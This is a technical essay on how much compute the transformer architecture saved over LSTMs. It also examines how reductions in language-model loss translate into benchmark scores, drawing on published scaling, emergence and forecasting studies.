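All four entries are above Christiano's threshold, so his concession about translation was probably right even though his figures were rough. The compute figures are estimates too, made by multiplying training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed per chip. For example, eight chips running at 9.5 trillion operations a second for 12 hours would perform the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations in the table. Recurrent networks use parallel chips less efficiently, so this method may overstate the number of operations they performed. The French ensemble figure is also uncertain, because *An In-depth Walkthrough on Evolution of Neural Machine Translation* gives the big transformer's French score as 41, not 41.8, and a score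 of 41 would fall just short of both ensembles in the table.

The factor is even larger against an older baseline. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model on English–French with 61 times less compute. That factor also reflects other people's ideas from the three years between the two systems, including attention, which earlier networks had used alongside recurrence.

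### An estimate from published losses

To estimate the transformer's contribution, Ho and colleagues collected results for over 400 language models, including 25 that they evaluated themselves, on three standard texts: the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia. About 231 of the models had the perplexity, publication date, parameter count and training set size that the analysis needed. For the main analysis, they kept at most three models from each paper to avoid counting one group's results many times over.

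"Algorithmic progress in language models" fitted about 90 versions of its effective-compute model to these results. It chose between them by repeatedly leaving out one data point and checking how well the rest predicted it. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in held-out results and implied that better methods alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave a doubling time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

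"Algorithmic progress in language models" isolates the transformer's effect by multiplying both penalties in the scaling law by an extra factor, between zero and one, that applies only to transformers. Fitted to data on 103 transformers and 127 other models, this factor lowered the loss by 4.6%, with an interval of 3.0% to 7.0%. At 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the largest budgets when the paper was written, a non-transformer would need 7.2x as much compute for the same improvement, with an interval of 3.3x to 45.7x. At 10²² FLOP, it would need 6.6x as much.

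The interval for the loss spans little more than a factor of two, while the interval for compute spans a factor of 14, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The version of the model they used has no irreducible loss, so the 4.6% applies to the whole loss. A 4.6% fall from a loss of 2.0 takes about 10x the compute on the published Chinchilla curve and about 50x on the 2024 refit. Those curves describe other text, so they can only show that 7.2x is plausible. If the 4.6% applied to the reducible part alone, it would correspond to only about 1.3x the compute.

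The method could reveal little about how the gain changes with scale. It applied a constant factor to both penalties, which does not change the exponents, so the estimated gain was bound to be nearly the same at 10²² FLOP as at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents changed over time, which fitted almost as well. They did not control for the length of text a model processes at once, although longer passages may favour transformers.

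Extending Ho and colleagues' doubling time over 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000x from better methods. The transformer would account for around 20% of that on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain of even 10,000x between any two models in their data. Training compute also grew about a million-fold over the same period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of better methods. Parker Whitfill argued in a 2025 note that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

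### An estimate from new experiments

Old results can't show how an LSTM and a transformer would have compared under the same training conditions, so Gundlach and colleagues trained both to find out where the 22,000x could have come from. They began with ablations, undoing one design choice at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is poor, since its predictions are as uncertain as an even choice among about 200 tokens, but 5.3 was the lowest loss that every variant could reach. The figures below are from a 2026 revision of their paper.

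| Design choice | Gain in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer, not after it | 1.87x |
| The optimiser AdamW in place of SGD | 1.67x |
| Encoding word order by rotation, not by added waves | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU in place of GeLU, two functions applied inside each layer | 1.17x |
| Different schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05x |

Multiplying the gains estimated for separate changes, as is usually done, can overstate their combined gain. Undoing four choices together required only 1.33x as much compute, compared with the 3.55x predicted by multiplication. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it does worse than in the car it was built for. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the total gain was 7.9x, whereas multiplying the separate estimates would have given 21.7x.

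The total at this small scale stays below 100x, even including generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better data (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x). Most of the 22,000x must have come from something else, and the researchers suspected changes whose value grows with compute.

They therefore trained families of models of different sizes on the same web text, with the same tokenizer and matched tuning. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute:

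- Modern transformer: exponent 0.093
- Transformer with the four later choices undone: exponent 0.089
- LSTM: exponent 0.067

The first two curves are nearly parallel, so the later refinements are worth about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's curve is shallower. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's budget raises its compute multiplier over the LSTM by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or 2.4. In the experiments, the multiplier grew from 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 to 29x at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolated to 2017 budgets, it reaches about 77x. Gundlach and colleagues call this slightly larger than the 60x they credit to Ho and colleagues. That number appears to be Hernandez and Brown's 61x for translation, which Ho and colleagues cite next to their own 7.2x.

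Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that amount of compute, moving from an LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's proportions of parameters to text gives a gain of 352x, and moving on to Chinchilla's proportions gives another 3.7x. Changes whose gain doesn't vary with compute, including mixture of experts, contribute a further 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of that product and about 72% of the full 22,000x. A factor of 6.5 remains unexplained, and they suggest it could come from data selection, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents.

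The 3.7x gain from rebalancing is calculated from the published Chinchilla constants, and the 2024 refit gives about 2.3x. The 352x for the transformer comes from removing the rebalancing gain from a curve for well-proportioned transformers, so a smaller rebalancing gain would increase the transformer's share without changing the total.

The experiments ran from about 10¹⁶ to a little over 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the estimate extrapolates from them to a target some five orders of magnitude higher. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total would change if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger. With the curves held to their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across that range, so the source of the gains is more certain than their size.

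The result also depends on the choice of LSTM. They used a plain single-layer network without attention, of a kind available in 2012, rather than a later variant. The recurrent systems that Vaswani and colleagues had to beat were stronger, so the 77x includes more than the 2017 gain. They also point out that less work has gone into scaling LSTMs than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. However, their models processed only 128 tokens at a time, which may hide some of the transformer's advantage on long passages.

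When a gain depends on scale, the rate of progress also depends on the reference point. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2x relative to ordinary transformers because the example includes no new inventions.

### Did recurrent networks stop benefiting from scale?

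Christiano had said he would be surprised by an idea that turned a method that wasn't scaling into one that was. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied under the transcript that the transformer was such an idea. Almost nobody had built an LSTM with more than 100 million parameters, and a graph by Kaplan and colleagues seemed to show recurrent networks levelling off around that size. He also cited a study of speech models in which transformers were already twice as efficient as LSTMs and had the steeper curve. He extended those curves and estimated that the transformer's advantage was about 6x, which he considered a lower bound because the speech models had almost reached their irreducible loss. Without transformers, he argued, OpenAI might have spent $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3 and seen it fail, and the field would have settled for small models.

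Christiano doubted that anyone could know this. What would have happened depends on what other researchers would have tried, and by 2017 many of them were already combining LSTMs with attention. In the original conversation, he had described the transformer as roughly such a network with the LSTM removed. If attention had become popular but the transformer had been late, somebody might soon have removed the LSTM too.

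He also did not think that such a graph implied a hard takeoff. That would require people to still be using methods that stall at around 10²⁵ FLOP when AI research already had 10³⁰ available, so that a new idea suddenly gave a speedup of more than tenfold. He expected progress to become smoother as a field grows, even though the reward for an idea that improves scaling also grows.

The later experiments support Gwern's claim that LSTMs gain less from each increase in compute. The transformer's advantage widened with scale, which a single figure such as 7.2x leaves out. But the LSTMs were still improving at the largest size Gundlach and colleagues tried. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their fits predict a loss of about 3.2 for an LSTM and 2.7 for a transformer, a large gap, though the LSTM is still improving. Their largest LSTM was only a fifth of the size at which Gwern saw LSTMs begin to level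 off, so the loss may still level off at larger sizes. If it does, the transformer's compute multiplier has no upper limit.

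## How a fall in loss becomes a change in task score

Apart from the translation scores, the estimates of the transformer's gain all measure how well a model predicts text. Christiano's reply to the 10x claim in December 2021 was that such a gain would carry over only partly to other tasks. Getting from loss to a task score takes a second conversion, and the link to compute weakens along the way. For a multiple-choice test, the conversion runs through four quantities:

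1. The general loss, measured on ordinary text.
2. The answer loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the text of the correct answer after reading the question.
3. The correct answer's share, which is p divided by the total probability of all the answers on offer.
4. The score, which counts a question as right if the correct answer has the largest share.

### What each step discards

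Very few tokens in ordinary text are relevant to any one task. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on the knowledge that a test covers, and a new method lowers the loss on those tokens from 4 nats to 2. The model now gives each of them 7.4 times the probability, but its general loss falls by only 0.002. Starting from a loss of 2.0 on the published Chinchilla curve, 4% more compute would lower the general loss by the same amount. Two models with almost the same general loss can therefore perform very differently on a task.

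Researchers who want to predict a model's score on a particular test often measure its loss on that test's correct answers. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a scene. In the example, a woman is trying to bathe a dog, and the answer loss counts only the words of the correct ending, "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again".

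An answer loss on a single question corresponds to exactly one probability, but an average loss over several questions does not determine the average probability. For example, a model that gives the correct answers to two questions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the same average loss, 0.69 nats, as one that gives them 0.25 and 1, but the second model's average probability is higher.

Dividing by the total does more damage, because it brings in the wrong answers. Two imaginary models might give these probabilities to the four answers to a question, with the rest going to other text:

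| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Wrong answer A | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Wrong answer B | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Wrong answer C | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Answer loss | 5.5 nats | 3.9 nats |
| Correct answer's share | 40% | 40% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct answer five times the probability that the smaller model did, but it gives wrong answer A eight times the probability. The loss on the correct answer improves, but that answer's share of the total probability across the answer options does not, and the model now gets the question wrong.

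Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much each step weakens the correlation with training compute. They tested five model families, including checkpoints (copies saved during training), on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question, they calculated the correlation between a model's training compute and its result. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a rank correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only 40% did when the result was the correct answer's share of the probability across the answer choices, and fewer still did when the result was marked right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

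Part of the last drop comes from scoring each answer as simply right or wrong. Even in the most orderly pattern possible, where a family gets a question wrong up to some amount of compute and right at every larger one, the rank correlation exceeds 0.75 only if the switch falls in the middle half of the models. That doesn't explain the larger drop from 90% to 40%, since the share can take any value between zero and one. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute that drop to the wrong answers. More compute usually raised the probability of the wrong answers along with the correct answer's, but by very uneven amounts. At any given probability for the correct answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude. They argue that these fluctuations don't simply cancel out over a whole test, because a shift from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is close to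 beating the correct answer.

### A worked curve

Each question has its own turning point, but a test score adds up many questions. If most of them switch from wrong to right at some middling amount of compute, and fewer switch very early or very late, the score follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. For a four-choice test, an invented example is

score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 24)))

where x is the logarithm of training compute to base 10, so x = 24 means 10²⁴ FLOP. Guessing gives 25%, the curve levels off at 100%, and it is steepest at 10²⁴ FLOP, where the score is 62.5%. The table sets this curve beside the general loss from the published Chinchilla constants.

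| Compute at the start | Score at the start | Fall in loss from 10x compute | Points gained from 4x compute | Points gained from 10x compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 25.2% | 0.19 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 10²³·⁵ | 45.2% | 0.08 | 21 | 35 |
| 10²⁵ | 91.1% | 0.05 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 10²⁷ | 99.8% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The largest fall in loss adds about one point to the score, while a fall less than half that size adds 35. The gain in score from a "4x" or "10x" compute multiplier therefore depends on where on the curve the model starts.

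The conversion can also run backwards, from a score s to the compute that would produce it:

x = 24 + ½ · ln((s − 0.25) / (1 − s))

If a new method adds two points to a task score, the equivalent compute multiplier depends on the starting score. Without the method, going from 50% to 52%, in the middle of the curve, would take 1.15x the compute. Going from 26% to 28%, near the floor, or from 97% to 99%, near the top, would take 3.7x, so the same gain there is nearly a "4x" improvement.

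Multipliers from the ends of the curve are also the least reliable. On a test with 1,000 questions, the measured score of a model whose true score is 26% has a standard error of 1.4 points. The model will score below 25% about one time in four, and the formula then gives no answer.

Flawed test questions make scores near the ceiling hard to interpret. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly labelled questions, so even a perfect model may not reach 100%. If the worked curve levelled off at 98% instead, a score of 97% would correspond to 3.5 times as much compute. A few bad questions can therefore change a multiplier by about as much as the improvement someone is trying to measure.

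### When the score rises abruptly

The curve in the worked example needs more than a hundredfold increase in compute to rise from 10% to 90% of its range. Some scores rise much faster, and researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes one way a score can rise this quickly. Each model has a continuous score Z on a task, but the benchmark only records whether Z exceeds a threshold τ, so the reported ability is the probability that Z > τ. If Z rises steadily and varies little from question to question, it passes τ on nearly all the questions at about the same point.

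Long answers have a similar effect. Suppose all ten tokens of a test answer must be right, and the loss on each token halves with every tenfold increase in compute. If the model samples its answer, it gets the whole answer right with probability e^(−10 · loss).

| Compute | Loss per answer token | Probability of each token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
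| 10 C | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 C | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 C | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 C | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

A model that gets 0.03% of answers right succeeds about once in 3,000 questions, so it will usually score zero on a test with 1,000 questions. Someone looking only at the last column could conclude that the ability appeared after 10 C, although the loss fell at the same rate throughout.

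Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that metrics that give no credit for partly correct answers make smooth progress look abrupt. When they scored addition with metrics that gave credit for getting some of the digits right, performance improved gradually with model size, as Quanta Magazine explained. The article also quoted scientists who thought that this did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

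Later work supports those doubts. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in training, using MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test. Accuracy began to improve only once the general loss had fallen below a certain value, and so did two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices. Rounding each answer to right or wrong can't explain the threshold in these two measures, because neither of them rounds. However, the Brier score still depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that using it did little to restore the link to compute.

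Stronger evidence comes from cases in which the probability of a single correct token jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints, which were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at a different time in each run, but earlier on average in larger models. It occurred in all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs of the smaller models never made it.

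The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention weights. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 attention heads (units that each compute their own weights) from the model just after the jump into the model just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the model had probably performed worse before the jump because it had not yet learned those patterns. The models are small and each test used a single prompt, although the researchers confirmed the findings with more prompts.

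An abrupt change like this can occur while the overall loss falls smoothly. In a second experiment, a one-layer transformer learned to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on three input bits. The total loss stayed flat for long stretches and fell in steps, each when the model learned the rule for one of the bits. Ordinary text requires far more skills, and if a model learns them at different times, the steps will combine into a smooth curve.

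Averages over training runs can hide jumps in the same way. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes scores that split into two groups depending on the random seed used for training. If half the runs at a given model size solve a task and half fail, the average score is 50%, though no single model scores close to that. A smooth curve through such averages shows the probability that a model will have the ability, which is less useful to someone who can afford only one large run.

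The choice of metric explains some abrupt rises in task score but not all of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent, such as using a continuous score, separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts.

### How well such curves predict

A forecaster can estimate a larger model's score by fitting a curve to the results of smaller ones. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), from Epoch AI, tested this on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers calculated each model's general loss from its size and training data, fitted a sigmoid from loss to score, and checked the curve against stronger models left out of the fit. The scores came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks.

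Bhagia and colleagues instead predicted task scores in two steps, with the answer loss as the intermediate quantity. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 1% of the compute of the two models whose scores they wanted to predict. They fitted one curve, with the same form as the Chinchilla formula, to predict the answer loss from model size and the amount of training data, and a second, a sigmoid, to predict the score from the answer loss. The two target models had 7 and 13 billion parameters and used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest run on the ladder.

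Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, left out the loss altogether. Their formula goes straight from compute C to the score Q:

−ln Q = A / C^α

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested the formula on the largest. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores zero. They present the formula as an empirical fit and do not explain why it should hold across benchmarks. The ten-token example above follows the formula exactly, because in that example −ln Q is ten times the loss per token and the loss falls as a power of compute.

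Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, replaced the loss with a measure of how well a model follows an expert's written solution. The model reads the solution, and the researchers record, for example, whether each of the expert's tokens was among the model's top five predictions. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gave 80 candidate metrics, and used early checkpoints to choose one for each test. They then predicted the final scores of one 7-billion-parameter model from the first 6% of its training.

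| Source | Predicts the score from | Extrapolation in compute | Average error | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General loss | 10x | 6 points | Combined scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU |
| Bhagia and colleagues | Answer loss | 80x and 200x | 4 points | 8 multiple-choice tests |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Compute | Up to 6.7x | 2 points | 12 tests, including maths and code |
| Patel and colleagues | Agreement with expert solutions | 18x | 2.4 points | 10 tests of knowledge and common sense |

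On the worked curve, an error of 4 points in a predicted score near 50% corresponds to a factor of about 1.3 in compute. Near 95%, the same error corresponds to a factor of 2 if the true score is lower than predicted and nearly 7 if it is higher. A method can therefore predict scores well and still estimate a compute multiplier poorly.

The averages also hide large differences between tests. Epoch AI predicted over half of the individual BIG-Bench tasks with less than 10% error, but its predictions for a minority were far off, especially for multiple-choice tasks. Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores to within 2 points on four tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. On two sets of science questions, they overestimated the answer loss by 7% to 16% and so predicted scores that were too low. General loss on web text gave better predictions for those two. Krajewski and colleagues had their largest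 error, 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Patel and colleagues' metric had less than half the average error of curves based on general loss or compute, but it had the smallest error on only five of the ten tests.

It isn't clear whether it helps to predict the loss first and then predict the score from the loss. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict scores directly from model size and data, they were off by more than 30 points on average. But Krajewski and colleagues found that a direct formula was more accurate on their own models, with a relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% to 6.7% for two versions that predicted the answer loss first. They think that errors in the first step grow in the second. However, they extrapolated over a much shorter distance than Bhagia's team, and they fitted the direct formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance.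 Their result is good evidence about short extrapolations from models that can already do the task, but we can't infer much from it about a jump of 200x.

Later in 2026, Chen and colleagues still predicted task scores by way of the answer loss, with separate curves for each of 17 tasks. For a model left out of the fit, they predicted a combined score of 0.3837 and observed 0.3865. They also used the curves in reverse, to estimate the compute needed to match GPT-3's scores. They project that an ordinary transformer would need about 2.5 to 3.5 times as much compute as their modified design, if the trends continue beyond the models they measured.

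All these methods work poorly when the small models score no better than chance, because many different curves then fit the data equally well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making the test easier. In one version, the model sees a worked solution with some words hidden. Without hints, the models in one family stayed near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%. The paper fits a single sigmoid that predicts the score from both compute and the amount of help, then sets the help to zero to predict the score on the original test.

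Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute, and they came within 3 points. This prediction used a stronger form of help, in which a better model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. The actual score was 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced its error by only a point. With hidden words and partial solutions, the median error over several model families and tests was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. The researchers chose cases in which some models scored zero and others did not, so the 21 points show how large the error of ordinary curves can be when some scores are zero, rather than how large it usually is.

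Most of these curves describe models that share a design and training data. Patel and colleagues also compared 18 models from six families on six hard reasoning tests. The models' ranking by general loss had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with their ranking by score. A combination of the researchers' own metrics reached 0.81 on tests that they had not used to choose the combination.

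## Why models with equal loss can differ on tasks

Models from different families can have the same loss but very different task scores, mainly because the loss averages over every token in a text, while a task may depend on only a few of them.

Suppose two models read the sentence "Sam added 17 and 25 and got 42" and assign these probabilities to its tokens:

| Token | Model A | Cost in bits | Model B | Cost in bits |
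|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sam" | 1/128 | 7 | 1/32 | 5 |
| " added" | 1/64 | 6 | 1/32 | 5 |
| " 17" | 1/64 | 6 | 1/64 | 6 |
| " and" | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| " 25" | 1/64 | 6 | 1/64 | 6 |
| " and" | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| " got" | 1/4 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| " 42" | 1/2 | 1 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Average | | 4 | | 4 |

Both models have a loss of 4 bits, or 2.77 nats, per token. But if they sample the last token, Model A gets the sum right half the time and Model B once in 64 attempts. Model B has the same average loss because it predicts names, verbs and conjunctions better, which doesn't help with sums. If Model B also gave "Sam" a probability of 1/16, its loss would fall to 3.875 bits, lower than Model A's, but it would be no better at the sum.

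More generally, we can sort tokens into kinds, such as names, grammar and the results of sums, and write the loss as

L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + f₃L₃ + …

where f₁ is the share of tokens of the first kind and L₁ is the average loss on them. Many combinations of L₁, L₂ and L₃ give the same L. The loss can still determine task performance if all the models in a comparison improve on the different kinds of token in the same pattern, so that each value of L goes with only one combination. Whether real models do this is an empirical question.

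### Giving some tokens more weight

If averaging causes the problem, a weighted average that favours the relevant tokens should predict task scores better. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, tested this on more than 50 published models from series such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They measured each model's loss on 550 examples, which they took from the benchmarks themselves, and calculated

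C = −(1/N) · Σ w · ln p(token | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of characters and w is a token's weight. A small language model with an extra layer set the weights. The researchers fitted a sigmoid from C to the task score, adjusted the weights to reduce the error, and repeated both steps. They used the smaller models in each series for this and then predicted the scores of larger ones. These are the typical errors (the square roots of the mean squared errors they report), in percentage points:

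| Test | Weighted loss | Plain average loss | Loss on the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| C-Eval | 6.1 | 16.3 | 18.9 |
| BBH, a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The plain average did best only on HellaSwag, perhaps because its answers are stretches of ordinary prose. In one BBH problem, people repeatedly swap coloured balls, and the task is to work out who ends up with which ball. The highest weights in that problem were on tokens that a model can predict only by following the swaps.

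The answer loss worked well for Bhagia and colleagues within one family of models, but it did worst here on every test. Ge and colleagues think differences in training data affect how a model predicts the tokens of an answer, so the same answer loss reflects different abilities in different families.

The researchers chose the weights in the weighted loss to match task scores, which gave it an advantage. They tested it on only about ten models, mostly larger versions of models used in the fit. The results are good evidence that averaging discards useful information, but they don't show that the same weights would work for a model family that wasn't used in the fit.

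Weighting tokens by a simple rule can also fail. Patel and colleagues tested a loss over expert solutions that gives more weight to tokens to which the expert model assigned high probability. It ranked their 18 models slightly worse than general loss did, with a rank correlation of 0.33 instead of 0.36. When they used a procedure to select one metric from their collection, the average correlation rose to 0.54. The metric selected most often was the rate at which a model's top prediction matched the expert's, with rare tokens weighted more heavily.

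### How often the loss predicts the score

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-analysed results that Samir Gadre and colleagues had published a year earlier. Gadre's team trained transformers of various sizes on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks, including HellaSwag and parts of BIG-Bench. They also measured each model's loss on validation text, which is held back from training.

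Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable if its score lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as an exponential. They judged this by the shape of the plotted results and gave no numerical cutoff for a close fit. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. On the other 28, the score fell as the loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or followed an S-shaped curve.

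The loss may still determine the score on the other 61%. If every model lies on the same curve, and that curve is S-shaped or rises and then falls, the loss determines the score exactly, even though a straight line fits badly. These shapes make it hard to predict a larger model's score from smaller ones, which was the question in the re-analysis. Only scatter, where models with the same loss have different scores, is direct evidence against the loss as a measure of ability. Even scatter can result from a short test or a task so hard that all the models are guessing.

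Krajewski and colleagues present their formula as an answer to such claims of unreliability. But it predicts the score from compute, not from loss, so its success doesn't show that two models with equal loss will do equally well on tasks.

The re-analysis also showed that the choice of validation text can change which models look better. Some of Gadre's models had trained on the web text in C4 and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture that includes computer code. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better when Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against loss on C4, but the C4 models looked better when the same scores were plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages.

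The averaging argument suggests why. If one model is trained on web text and another on web text and code, and both answer 40% of the questions correctly, the second probably has a slightly higher loss on web text, because it was trained on less of it, and a much lower loss on code. The second model will therefore seem better at the questions when models are compared at equal loss on web text, and the first will seem better when they are compared at equal loss on code. The choice of validation text changes the shares f₁, f₂ and f₃ in the formula above, and no choice is neutral when the models were trained on different text.

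Some of the irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up, not from any difference between loss and ability. The re-analysis compared Gadre's results with those of Ian Magnusson and colleagues on ten tasks that both teams used. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in Magnusson's results but changed direction in Gadre's, where each question had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Magnusson's results showed no trend, but his models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

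### Same data, same curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints and changed the training text, the tokenizer, the architecture, the model's size, the length of text it processes at once and the settings of the optimiser. After each change, they checked whether the models still lay on the same curve

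L_test ≈ K · (L_general − E_general)^κ + E_test

L_test is the answer loss, L_general is the general loss, and E_test and E_general are their irreducible parts. K and κ are fitted constants.

Changing the training text moved the curve a long way. The other changes moved it little or not at all, even switching between Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text as a recurrent network does. The table shows four models with about 420 million parameters, each after training on roughly 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and the general loss is an average over five collections of text.

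| Model and training text | General loss | MMLU answer loss | HellaSwag answer loss | Average answer loss, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.88 |
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 4.04 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 4.75 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 4.78 |

All four models have almost the same general loss. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the average answer loss by at most 0.16, but replacing FineWeb-Edu with C4 raises it by 0.74 or 0.87. Most of that rise comes from the exam questions in MMLU, and the loss on HellaSwag hardly changes.

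The match between architectures is close but not exact. On held-out FineWeb-Edu text, the Llama and Mamba models from the first two rows both have a loss of 2.90. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, Mamba's answer loss is 5.27 and Llama's is 5.73. A smaller Mamba model has a higher FineWeb-Edu loss, 2.98, but its ARC-Easy loss of 5.42 is still lower than Llama's, so ranking these two models by FineWeb-Edu loss would put them in the wrong order for ARC-Easy.

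The finding is also limited because Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the answer loss, not the percentage of correct answers. One of their Mamba models followed the curve on ARC-Challenge but never scored above chance. They noticed a possible exception among published models that use the same parameters to read tokens and to predict them. They also cite work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy.

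*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) named this pattern the "perplexity–capability correspondence". It claims that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, even when nobody can predict those capabilities in advance. Nicholas Lourie and Kyunghyun Cho also wrote the critical re-analysis of 2025. They see no contradiction between the two papers, because a task score can be hard to extrapolate and still be the same for any two models with equal loss.

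They tested the correspondence on transformers with 4 to 134 million parameters. Some rescaled signals before each layer and others rescaled them afterwards, a design choice that Gundlach and colleagues estimated at 1.87x. On several tasks easy enough for such small models, both designs showed the same relationship between loss and accuracy. The test is limited because the two designs are closely related, and the researchers recommend repeating it in each new experiment.

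If models with equal loss always had equal task scores, a compute multiplier would be the same on every task. Suppose a new method reaches a loss ℓ with compute C and the old method needs 4C. If a task's score is the same function g of loss for both methods, both score g(ℓ) at those budgets. The old method then needs four times the compute to match the new one's score, as long as a lower loss still improves the score on that task. If the function differs between the methods, the multiplier can be 4x on loss, 10x on one task and less than 1x on another.

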